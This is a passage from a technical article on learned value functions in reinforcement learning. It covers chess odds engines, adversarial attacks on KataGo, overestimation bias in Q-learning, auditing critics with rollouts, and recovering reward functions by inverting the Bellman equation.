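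Searching further did not always help. Leela's search builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where Q is the average value found so far and

U(s,a) = c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

favours moves that the network considers likely (a high P) and that the search has rarely visited. N counts visits, and c is a constant. The search applies the same rule to the opponent's moves, from the opponent's point of view. With more visits it therefore concentrates on the opponent's best reply, and its values move towards minimax, even when the real opponent would not find that reply.

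Joshi's search-contempt applies the usual rule to the engine's own moves but changes it for the opponent's. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search freezes each reply's share of the visits and chooses later replies at random in those proportions. Suppose that in the sharp line a natural-looking reply loses and a hard-to-find one wins for the opponent. If the shares freeze after five visits, four of them to the natural reply, the line's value stays near 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 however long the search runs. The ordinary search would shift its visits to the winning reply and approach −1. The frozen shares come from the network's early estimates and are not fitted to the errors of a particular human.

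Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Ordinary search got worse beyond 800 positions, while search-contempt kept improving because it used the extra search for the engine's own play and kept the assumed opponent as weak as before. The odds bots gained about 150 Elo points against humans online. In a 100-game match from the normal starting position, search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17 against ordinary search. Ordinary search was using the high temperature meant for training, so the result concerns the quality of training games more than peak strength.

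The bots have since beaten some of the best human players. Kaufman reports three matches between Hikaru Nakamura and Leela in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura drew in bullet chess when Leela started without its queen, lost 14 to 2 in blitz when it started without a knight, and lost 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook.

Humans do better in longer games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 rook-odds games in which the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321. In blitz at the same odds, against grandmasters ranked in the world's top 50, its performance rating was 2909. The gap of roughly 600 points is larger than the usual difference in quality between blitz and classical play, which is about 500. With the same engine and handicap, Leela's position is worth less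 against an opponent who has more time and so makes fewer mistakes.

An engine also loses points when it assumes too strong an opponent. In Jerusalem, Leela performed better against titled players (2417) than against the whole field. It is set to assume an opponent good enough to score 50 percent at the given odds, so it often allows a draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, although Leela would probably have outplayed them later, while stronger players play on and sometimes lose.

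In March 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a series of at least 30 blitz games against a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, after which the organiser, grandmaster Larry Kaufman, allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower pace. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 in blitz, outscored the bot, by 20 points to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day. The next best, Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32. The bot's performance rating was about 2580 in FIDE blitz terms. Kaufman then started a challenge in which the bot plays without its two knights, which he considers a slightly larger handicap.

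Ratings from online games should be treated with some caution, since players choose their own games and may not take them seriously. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that such statistics favour Leela. The Jerusalem event is better evidence because it had prizes and safeguards against cheating.

### When the engine is losing and rates itself as winning

Odds games exploit human mistakes, but a value network can also be wrong about its own side. Joshi shows a chess position that Leela's network rates as practically even (0.004) but a deeper search rates as practically lost (−0.82). Ordinary self-play avoids the move that leads there, so the position seldom appears in training and nothing corrects the estimate.

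In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find such blind spots in KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, and beat it. They kept KataGo's network fixed during the training. When searching ahead, the attacking program used that network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo played like the attacker. It won more than 97 percent of its games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings, yet it lost to human amateurs.

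The main attack on KataGo let it build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed close to 100% until shortly before the capture, when it was too late to save the stones. Letting KataGo search much further made the attack succeed less often but did not stop it. A strong amateur among the researchers learned the attack and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot.

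KataGo's near-certainty of winning was wrong in two ways during such a game. While the ring could still be saved, KataGo was ahead on the board and its high value could be correct for perfect play, but the value was wrong as a forecast for KataGo itself, which was going to neglect the ring. Once the ring was doomed, the estimate was wrong for any pair of players. An evaluation from self-play depends on the program's own future moves as much as on its opponent's, and the attacker led KataGo into positions where it played far below its usual standard.

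In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made ring positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some of the defended programs resisted the old attack, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the same ring. Joshi suggests that self-play with search-contempt could make programs less vulnerable because it steers games towards positions the network misjudges, but reports no test of this in Go.

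### Positions without a value of their own

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so its minimax value depends only on what can happen next. In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and the value of a decision can depend on what the opponent would have done with different cards.

Suppose player A has a strong hand or a weak one, each with probability one half. Player B's hand beats the weak hand and loses to the strong one, but B can't see which A has. The pot contains 2 chips. A can check or bet 2 chips. If A checks, the better hand takes the pot. If A bets, B can fold and give up the pot, or call with 2 chips, in which case the better hand takes everything. A always bets the strong hand and sometimes bluffs with the weak one.

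If B calls and A was bluffing, B gains 4 chips, the pot plus A's bet. Otherwise B loses 2. The value of calling is therefore 6w − 2, where w is the probability that a bet comes from the weak hand:

| How often A bets the weak hand | Chance that a bet is a bluff, w | Value of calling for B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | −2 |
| Half the time | 1/3 | 0 |
| Always | 1/2 | +1 |

B's cards, the pot and the bet are the same in all three rows. No amount of looking ahead from B's decision can distinguish the rows, because they differ only in how A plays the weak hand, and A has already made that choice. The value of A's bet also depends on B's strategy. With the strong hand, betting brings A 2 chips if B always folds and 4 if B always calls.

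The game as a whole still has a minimax value. If A bluffs with half of the weak hands and B calls half of the bets, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A then averages 3 chips with the strong hand and 0 with the weak one, or 1.5 overall. If B knows that A always bluffs, B can call every time and hold A to an average of 1. But if A stops bluffing while B keeps calling, A's average rises to 2. Contempt carries the same risk in chess, since a line chosen for an opponent who errs may lose to one who plays accurately.

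Poker programs can include the missing information in a network's input. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses public belief states, which combine the visible cards and bets with the probability of each hidden hand, given both players' strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, each such state has a single value under optimal play. The paper's program, ReBeL, reached superhuman strength in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In the small game above, B's decision after the bet is worth 0 when the chance of a bluff is one third and 1 chip when it is one half.

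## How far do learned critics stray from the true value?

KataGo's worst errors came in positions that were rare in its training games. Critics also make errors in familiar situations, often in a predictable direction. Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its target takes the maximum of several noisy estimates.

### Why the maximum is too high

Suppose a state offers two actions, each with a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate of each is off by +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 unless both errors are negative, which happens one time in four. The higher estimate therefore averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, although each estimate averages 0.

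More actions make the excess larger. Thrun and Schwartz worked out a bound in 1993 for errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With m actions, the m errors divide that interval into m + 1 gaps with the same average length, 2ε/(m + 1). The largest error lies one gap below the top, at ε − 2ε/(m + 1) on average, and the target multiplies it by γ. The target is therefore too high by up to

γε (m − 1)/(m + 1).

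With ε = 1, the fraction is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of an Atari joystick. The excess reaches the bound only if all actions are equally good. If one action beats the others by more than 2ε, the maximum always picks it and the bias disappears.

The maximum over actions can be too high even when the errors aren't random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) proves that if m actions are equally good and their errors sum to zero, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. The paper also fits a curve to the true values at a few sample points for each of ten actions. The highest of the ten curves lies above the truth almost everywhere, because each curve is wrong in different places between its sample points. A more flexible curve passes through every sample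 point but has larger errors elsewhere, so a larger network won't necessarily fix the problem.

Random rewards have a similar effect. *ADDQ* (2025) studies a simple task with k actions whose rewards have standard deviation σ. After n episodes, Q-learning overestimates the value by at least on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, so halving this lower bound takes about four times as many episodes.

### How the excess spreads

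Bootstrapping passes the excess on to earlier states. Imagine an endless task in which every state has two actions, both lead to the next state, and neither ever pays anything. All true values are 0. If each update leaves a fresh error of +1 or −1 in every estimate, the maximum adds 0.5 at each step, and the average excess B in the action values settles where

B = γ(B + 0.5), so B = 0.5γ/(1 − γ).

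This is 4.5 when γ is 0.9 and 49.5 when γ is 0.99. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) found a similar dependence on the discount in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, where they trained a deep Q-learning agent to balance a pole. The agent could earn at most 200 points per episode, but with a γ of 0.999 the critic overestimated the value of the starting state by 1,459. With a γ of 0.97 it overestimated by 3.5, and the agent balanced the pole just as well.

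Overestimating every value by the same amount would do no harm, because the agent only compares actions. In practice the overestimate differs between states, and bootstrapping then makes the routes to the most overestimated states look best. Unlike delusional bias, this error occurs even when a table stores every value separately.

### Comparing estimates with what the agent collects

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, uses one critic to choose the action and another to estimate its value. In the two-action example, the second critic's error is +1 or −1 with equal probability whichever action the first critic chooses, so the average error is 0.

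Double DQN applies this idea to DQN, the deep Q-learning agent for Atari. The current network chooses the action, and DQN's target network, a delayed copy, evaluates it.

To measure the bias, van Hasselt and colleagues averaged the highest Q-value in each state an agent visited during test phases of 125,000 steps. They also ran the best trained policy and averaged the discounted returns it collected from the states it visited. Without bias, the two averages would agree at the end of training. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, by amounts that varied widely. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew enormously, and scores fell as the estimates rose.

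Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, its median score was 114.7, compared with 93.5 for DQN. But the accuracy of the estimates is only loosely related to how well an agent plays, and DQN played Pong optimally despite a slight overestimate.

Double DQN reduces overestimation but doesn't remove it, because its delayed copy of the network shares many of the current network's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that it still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents never scored. Their method trains two sets of Q-values on different samples of experience, and each set evaluates the action that the other chooses. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved scores in 47.

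In that version the two sets of Q-values share most of one network. When Nagarajan and colleagues used two separate networks, the estimates fell so far that they were often too low. Aggregate scores were still 23 percent above Double DQN's, compared with 31 percent for the shared network. Giving each separate network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed performance. So the more accurate critic was not always more useful for training.

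### Estimates that are too low

Double Q-learning is unbiased when all actions are equally good, and also when one is so much better that the first critic always picks it. In between, its estimates are too low on average. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, again with errors of +1 or −1. The first critic picks the worse action one time in four, when it underestimates the better action and overestimates the worse one. Over all cases, the second critic's estimate for the chosen action averages 0.75 and the ordinary maximum averages 1.25, while the true value of the best action is 1.

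Clipped double Q-learning, which TD3 and SAC use, is more cautious. It trains two critics towards one shared target, which contains the lower of their two estimates:

r + γ min( Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′) )

If each of two estimates of an action is off by +1 or −1, the lower one is 0.5 too low on average, the reverse of the first example. The actor pushes the error upward, since training steers it towards actions that the critics overrate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the remaining underestimation as the tradeoff for avoiding an explosive positive bias. Low estimates can also discourage an agent from trying unfamiliar actions, as *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) discusses.

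Underestimation can also sustain itself. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, give an example with two states and a γ of 0.99. Staying in the first state earns 1.1 per step. Leaving it earns 1 and leads to the second state, which earns 1 per step forever. The first state is worth 110 to an agent that always stays, and the second is worth 100. The critics' errors lie between −1 and 1.

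Suppose the critic's value for the first state is 100.16. Staying then looks worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and leaving looks worth 100. The gap of 0.26 is small compared with the errors, so the greedy choice is to stay only 62 percent of the time. The true value of staying 62 percent of the time is also 100.16, so on average the updates leave the estimate unchanged. The correct value of 110 is also a fixed point, because the gap is then 10, which is too large for the errors to reverse. Ren and colleagues prove that every such fixed point of double Q-learning is the true value of some randomised policy. They compare the low ones to saddle points, where learning can stall for a long time but not permanently.

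How much caution is right depends on the task. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, trained a single critic that predicts both the average of its target and the spread around it. The target then subtracts β times the spread from the next state's value, so β sets the degree of caution. Özalp compared the critic's predictions with the discounted returns from test episodes and found that the error became negative as β rose. The final scores on three simulated robots show the effect:

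| Robot | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,132 | 2,643 | 3,364 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,278 | 6,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 13,385 | 7,603 |

The critic overestimated values on Hopper at low β and underestimated them on HalfCheetah at high β. Özalp calls the choice of β the method's main bottleneck and sets it separately for each task. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) also proposes a method, for large action spaces, with a setting that moves the bias gradually from negative to positive. The sign of a critic's error can therefore depend on a number that the designer tuned for performance, so an observer can't assume that every critic is too optimistic.

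### Critics that fit their targets and miss the value

PPO's critic has no maximum in its target, so it lacks this source of bias, but it can still be far off. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) provided an early measurement on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The critic predicted its training targets accurately, even for states held out of training, but its outputs were off from the true values by about 50 percent. The targets contained the critic's own earlier estimates, so fitting them well did not guarantee a good fit to the returns. Even so, agents trained with the critic collected almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without one.

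*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models that learn to reason. It tracks explained variance, the share of the variation in the critic's targets that its outputs account for. With bootstrapped targets, explained variance quickly approached its maximum of 1 while policy training remained unstable. Training the critic on the final reward alone made training more stable and lowered explained variance to a believable level.

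In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PPO critics on mathematical reasoning. The state is the problem plus the answer so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value is the probability that the model will get the answer right from that state. Wang and colleagues estimated this probability by letting the model finish the answer many times from several points in each response.

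In one response, the model wrongly wrote that an equation's only solution was x = 0. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992 across that step, but the critic's output rose by 0.036. Across all responses, the critic was about as accurate as chance at judging the direction of change between neighbouring points. It was right 50.3 percent of the time early in training and 45.9 percent at the end.

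Wang and colleagues' critic adds up one contribution per token instead of predicting each value separately. With the policy held fixed, it got the direction of change right 53.9 percent of the time, against 51.1 percent for an ordinary critic trained with the same kind of loss. Both figures exclude changes too small to distinguish from measurement noise. The critic was still wrong nearly half the time, but average math scores rose by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models.

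Critics are better at coarse comparisons than at predicting the direction of small changes. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) also compared a standard PPO critic with values estimated from repeated continuations. At the last position tested, the critic ordered pairs of partial answers correctly about 78 percent of the time, but it scored only about 15 percent at picking the best of a group, on a scale corrected for lucky guesses. The paper's alternative critic reached about 94 and 50 percent on the same two measures. A critic can therefore separate promising answers from hopeless ones while giving almost no information about which sentence made the difference.

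### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

Measuring true values takes many runs of the policy. A cheaper check uses only recorded steps and asks how far the critic is from satisfying the Bellman equation. The Bellman error is the gap between the two sides:

Q(s,a) − average of [ r + γQ(s′,a′) ]

The value error is the gap between Q(s,a) and the true value. If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, the value error is zero too. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that a small but nonzero Bellman error implies little about the value error.

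If a critic's values are all exactly 100 too high and γ is 0.99, the left side of the Bellman equation is 100 too high and the right side is 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1. A second critic is off by +1 or −1 at random in every state. Its Bellman error is also about 1 in size on average, because the errors on the two sides don't reliably cancel. The two critics have about the same Bellman error, but the first is a hundred times further from the true values.

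The Bellman error of a step is generally the value error now minus γ times the average value error one step later. Errors with the same sign in neighbouring states nearly cancel, and bootstrapping tends to produce such errors. With an average Bellman error of 1 and a γ of 0.99, the average value error can be anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. At the last step of an episode, the Bellman error equals the full value error because the target contains no estimate, but this is only one step of many in a long episode.

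When transitions are missing from the data, a critic can have zero Bellman error and still be far from the true value. Suppose the records from the corridor contain only the step from S to M, with its reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. On these data, a critic that outputs 9 for S and 10 for M has a Bellman error of 0, and so does one that outputs 90 and 100, even though the prize is only 10.

Fujimoto and colleagues confirmed the problem on simulated robots. They trained one set of critics to minimise the Bellman error directly. They trained another by fitted Q-evaluation, which fits the critic repeatedly to targets from a frozen copy of itself. Some data came from the policy under evaluation and some from a noisier version that acted at random half the time. On HalfCheetah the results were:

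| Data | Method | Squared Bellman error | Value error, relative to the average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy | Direct minimisation | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Same policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Noisier policy | Direct minimisation | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noisier policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | 144.04 | 0.25 |

On the noisier data, the critic with the lower Bellman error had twice the value error. Bellman error is more useful for tracking one method on data from the policy itself, where Fujimoto and colleagues found that it rises and falls with value error.

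### A critic that can't see the whole state

Bootstrapping relies on the Markov condition, which allows the value of the next state to stand in for all the rewards from that state onward. An observation that leaves out part of the state breaks this condition, and the critic can then be wrong even if it is able to represent the correct values. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculates the error exactly for a small control problem.

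An agent sees a quantity v and tries to keep it near zero by pushing it up or down. A hidden quantity also pushes v, and its influence persists for a while. The agent's penalty is v² plus the square of its own push. Its policy sets the push to −kv plus random exploration, where k is the strength of the response. The critic estimates the expected future penalty as a constant plus multiples of v and v². The true expected penalty has the same form.

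The coefficient of v² is the curvature of the value function, and it determines how bad a deviation appears. Under the best policy of this kind, with k at 1.65, the true curvature is 1.11, but the critic learns 16.7. Its estimate for a v of 2 is therefore 66.8 higher than its estimate for zero, when the difference should be 4.4.

The error arises because the critic overestimates how long deviations in v last. Over a long run, the hidden pushes add as much motion as the control removes, so v looks almost as if it drifted freely. The critic's one-step target treats the next v as a complete description of the situation, so it carries this apparent drift forward at every step. The critic therefore counts the penalty for a deviation many times over, even though the control would soon remove it. More data would not help, because this training rule converges to 16.7.

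The exaggerated cost of deviations makes the actor push harder. On average, its updates stop only at a k of 24.8, where the agent's cost is 35 percent higher than under the best policy of this kind. That best policy's cost is only 10.4 percent higher than the ideal controller's, so most of the loss comes from learning rather than from the missing information. Gözel also started six simulated runs at the best k. All moved away from it and had reached about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps.

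Longer lookahead reduced the error. The parameter λ blends one-step targets with full returns. At a λ of 0.95 the cost had hardly improved, but at 0.99 the excess cost was only about one percent. PPO agents with neural networks behaved similarly, with a median cost of 0.318 at a λ of 0.9 and 0.234 at 0.99, compared with 0.220 for the best policy. Supplying the last 32 observations made little difference, although they contained enough information to estimate the hidden quantity. An agent needs longer lookahead when the hidden influence lasts longer, so a λ that is safe in one task may fail in another. The fifteen-fold error comes from one small linear system, and Gözel shows that changing the hidden influence changes how far learning drifts.

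### Auditing a critic by rollouts

The most direct way to check a critic is to run the policy many times from the same state, average the discounted returns of these runs, called rollouts, and compare the average with the critic's output. This requires a simulator that can restart from a given state, or a language model that can continue a given text.

The rollouts must follow the policy that the critic is meant to evaluate. For example, rollouts of the hesitant agent in the corridor would average 1.8 less than a perfect Q-learning critic's output for S, because that critic evaluates the greedy policy.

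The returns must also use the same reward and discount as training. For their Atari audit, Nagarajan and colleagues clipped the rewards to between −1 and 1, as in training, and discounted them. When a time limit cut off a test episode, they added the critic's value for the last state to the return. The measured return then depends partly on the critic being tested, but discounting made the added value negligible for nearly all the affected states. An audit of SAC's critic would also have to include the entropy bonus in the returns.

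An audit with more rollouts can detect smaller errors. In the corridor with the unreliable path, a run from S returns 9 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so single returns have a standard deviation of 3.6. The average of 100 rollouts has a standard error of 0.36, which is too large to reliably distinguish a critic's estimate of 7.5 from the true value of 7.2. Reducing the standard error to 0.036 takes 10,000 rollouts. Ranking states may not need that much precision, but inferring rewards from values can need more.

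An audit with only one run per state can estimate the average bias over many states, as van Hasselt and colleagues and Nagarajan and colleagues did, but not how accurate the critic is in each state. In the unreliable corridor, even a perfect critic would differ from single returns by a root-mean-square 3.6, purely because of chance events along the path.

The average bias alone is also misleading, because a critic that is 5 too high in half the states and 5 too low in the rest has an average bias of zero. For this reason, *MINT* (2026), a study of multi-step targets for old data, uses 100 rollouts per state to report both the signed bias and the root-mean-square error, in which errors of opposite sign can't cancel. Compared with an older correction, its method reduced the bias by a factor of 2.1 to 13.8, but the root-mean-square error by a factor of only 1.04 to 2.96.

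If the critic sees only part of the state, the choice of starting points also matters. In Gözel's problem, the same v can occur with many values of the hidden quantity. The true value for the critic's input is the average over those hidden values, weighted by how often each occurs with that input when the agent acts. An auditor should therefore start from full states saved during real runs. Always restarting with the hidden quantity at zero would test the critic in a situation the agent seldom meets.

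Saved states come mostly from the agent's usual behaviour, so an audit confined to them can miss the largest errors. KataGo's estimates would have passed a test on positions from ordinary games. An audit should also include states that an opponent, a fault or a change of policy could bring about. Each group needs separate results, because a few disastrous errors barely change an average over thousands of ordinary states.

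## Can the reward function be recovered from a learned critic?

An accurate critic's estimate combines reward with dynamics, policy and discount. The Bellman equation specifies how reward enters the estimate, so anyone who knows the other three can solve for the reward.

### Running the Bellman equation backwards

An action value is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of what follows. Moving the second part to the other side gives

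r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)],

where E stands for the average over the states to which action a can lead. In the corridor with the small prize, walking from S has a Q of 7.2 and V(M) is 8, so the step pays 7.2 − 0.9 × 8 = 0. At M both actions end the episode, so each Q equals the reward, 8 for going on and 0 for quitting. As *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this direction is much cheaper than the usual one. Getting from a reward function to the optimal Q means solving the whole learning problem, whereas getting back takes one subtraction per action.

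Besides Q, the calculation needs the dynamics, the discount factor and the policy that V assumes. (*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) instead takes the rewards as known and solves for the dynamics.) A wrong assumption about the discount or the policy produces a reward or penalty that doesn't exist. For the hesitant agent, Q is 7.2 for walking from S and 10 for going on from M. If the observer mistakes this on-policy critic for a Q-learning critic and uses the maximum, 10, as V(M), walking to M seems to have a reward of −1.8. With soft actor-critic, ignoring the entropy bonus can cause the opposite error. In the small-prize corridor at a temperature of 5, it would make the same step seem to have a reward of about 2.

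Recorded transitions can be used in place of a model of the dynamics. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) calculates Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each recorded transition, and the average over many visits to the same state and action is the reward. A single transition can give the wrong reward. Suppose an action has zero reward and leads with equal probability to a state with value 10 or a state with value 0. With γ = 0.9, its Q-value is 4.5, and a single transition gives a reward of either −4.5 or +4.5.

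The same randomness biases methods that adjust Q by minimising squared errors on single records. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that the average squared error equals the true squared Bellman error plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. In the example, the extra term is 0.81 × 25 = 20.25, even if Q is exactly right. Training can shrink this term by pulling the values of the two next states together, and more data doesn't remove the bias. Two independent next states for the same state and action would remove it, but a fixed set of records rarely contains them.

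Many critics, including PPO's, output only V. The Bellman equation for V averages over the agent's actions, so the subtraction gives only the reward averaged over the policy:

V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] = Σₐ π(a|s) r(s,a),

where E now also averages over the agent's choice of action. For the hesitant agent at M the result is 8. Going on might pay 10 and quitting 0, or going on 9 and quitting 4, and knowing that the agent goes on 80 percent of the time doesn't settle which. A problem with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 unknown rewards, and V supplies 100 equations. V is enough only if the reward depends on the state alone, because every action in a state then pays the same.

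### The four corridors again

The four corridors from the first section show how much an observer can learn from each additional output. Quitting at M has a Q of 0 in all of them.

| Setting | V(S) | V(M) | Q of going on at M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prize | 7.2 | 8 | 8 |
| Unreliable path | 7.2 | 8 | 8 |
| Hesitant agent | 7.2 | 8 | 10 |
| Steep discount | 7.2 | 10 | 10 |

As before, V(S) is the same in all the settings, and V(M) differs only in the one with the steep discount. The Q-value of going on distinguishes the hesitant agent, because it exceeds V(M) only if the agent sometimes takes a worse action. The small certain prize and the larger prize with an 80 percent chance have the same V and Q values everywhere.

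*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) covers the general case, where the reward may depend on the state in which a step ends. Two reward functions with the same average over next states produce the same Q. If a path succeeds 80 percent of the time, the reward for going on could be 10 for success and 0 for failure, 8 either way, or 5 for success and 20 for failure, since all three average 8. The paper also shows that any ambiguity in Q carries over to everything calculated from Q, so further analysis of the critic's outputs can't remove it.

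A record of what happens beyond M can distinguish a small prize from an unreliable path to a larger one. If the path succeeds 80 percent of the time and failure gives no reward, a value of 8 implies a prize of 8/0.8 = 10. The difference matters when the environment changes, because repairing the unreliable path would raise the value of going on to 10, while the small-prize corridor has nothing to repair.

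### Small errors in value, large errors in reward

The inversion computes the reward, a small number, by subtracting one large number from another. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step forever and γ is 0.99, so every state has a value of 100. If the critic is 2 too high everywhere, the recovered reward is 102 − 0.99 × 102 = 1.02, an error of 0.02. If it is 2 too high in one state and 2 too low in the next, the recovered reward is 102 − 0.99 × 98 = 4.98, so a 2 percent error in the values makes the reward almost five times its true value. With the signs of the errors reversed, the recovered reward is −2.98.

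The error in the recovered reward is the critic's Bellman error, measured with the true reward. This error grows with the horizon. If the true reward is 1 and the critic's values are off by 2 percent, with opposite signs in successive states, the recovered reward is off by 0.38 at γ = 0.9, 3.98 at γ = 0.99 and 39.98 at γ = 0.999.

Two critics that predict returns equally well can therefore differ greatly in how accurately the reward can be recovered from them. In the HalfCheetah test by Fujimoto and colleagues, the two training methods had the same value error on data from the evaluated policy, but judging by their Bellman errors, the recovered rewards would typically be off by about 1 for one method and about 6 for the other. For comparison, the expert that Garg and colleagues used on the same kind of robot earned about 5 per step.

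An observer can recover the total reward over many steps more reliably than the reward of a single step. The discounted reward collected over n steps equals the value at the start minus γⁿ times the expected value at the end, so errors in the value estimates between those points have no effect. Over 100 steps in the example, the true total is 63.4, and errors of 2 at both ends shift it by at most 2.73, or about 4 percent. However, the total doesn't show which steps produced the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns a mean and a spread for each Q-value. Passing both through the Bellman equation gives a range of plausible rewards instead of a single, misleadingly exact number.

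### What behaviour alone leaves open

Often there is no critic to invert. A human driver leaves only a record of situations and actions, and inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from such a record. Most recent work assumes that the agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as in soft actor-critic, so that better actions are more likely and no action has probability zero. With temperature α, such an agent's policy satisfies

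α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Behaviour thus reveals how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how much this leaves open. Pick any number v(s) for every state. Exactly one reward function makes the observed policy optimal and has v as its value function:

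r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The formula follows from setting Q(s,a) = v(s) + α log π(a|s), as the policy requires, and solving the Bellman equation for the reward. We also need to check that v is the value that goes with this Q. For an entropy-maximising agent, the value of a state is α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α). Substituting the chosen Q gives v(s) + α log Σₐ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. The Bellman equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the value function for this reward.

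In the small-prize corridor with a temperature of 5, the agent goes on 83.2 percent of the time. Three of the infinitely many reward functions that produce this behaviour are:

| Chosen v(S) | Chosen v(M) | Reward for walking to M | Reward for going on | Reward for quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.03 | 8.92 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.92 | −8.92 |
| 0 | 100 | −90 | 99.08 | 91.08 |

The top row shows the true rewards. The other rows differ from it only by potential-based shaping, so the gap between going on and quitting is 8 in all three. Cao and colleagues count how many reward numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, and the policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, which leaves n free, one number v(s) for each state.

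A critic can supply the missing numbers. For an agent of this kind, V and the policy together determine the reward of every action, while V alone gives only an average of those rewards. This requires a critic trained on the same reward, because one trained with shaping would give the shaped reward instead.

Setting v to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to the log of the policy, as in the middle row. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that this reward still gives the correct differences in value between policies in the same environment. From S, always going on is worth 7.2 and always quitting is worth 0 under the true rewards. Under the log-policy reward they are worth −0.83 and −8.03, which are also 7.2 apart.

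### Extra information that fixes the reward

Economists faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. Kang describes their standard solution, which Magnac and Thesmar set out in 2002. The analyst assumes that the reward of one action in each state is known. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine. In the corridor it could be quitting, with a reward of 0. Quitting then has a Q of 0, so V(M) is −5 × log 0.168 = 8.92, and going on must have a Q of 8.92 − 0.92 = 8. If the true reward for quitting were 3, the true reward for going on would be 11, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the behaviour.

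*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to cases where the average reward under some reference policy is known. It reduces the calculation to training a classifier that predicts the agent's actions and then solving one linear Bellman equation.

A second agent can replace the assumption. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors or different dynamics. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward with its own unknown v. Since both formulas describe the same reward, one can set them equal:

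α log( π(a|s) / π̃(a|s) ) = γ E[v(s′)] − v(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] + ṽ(s),

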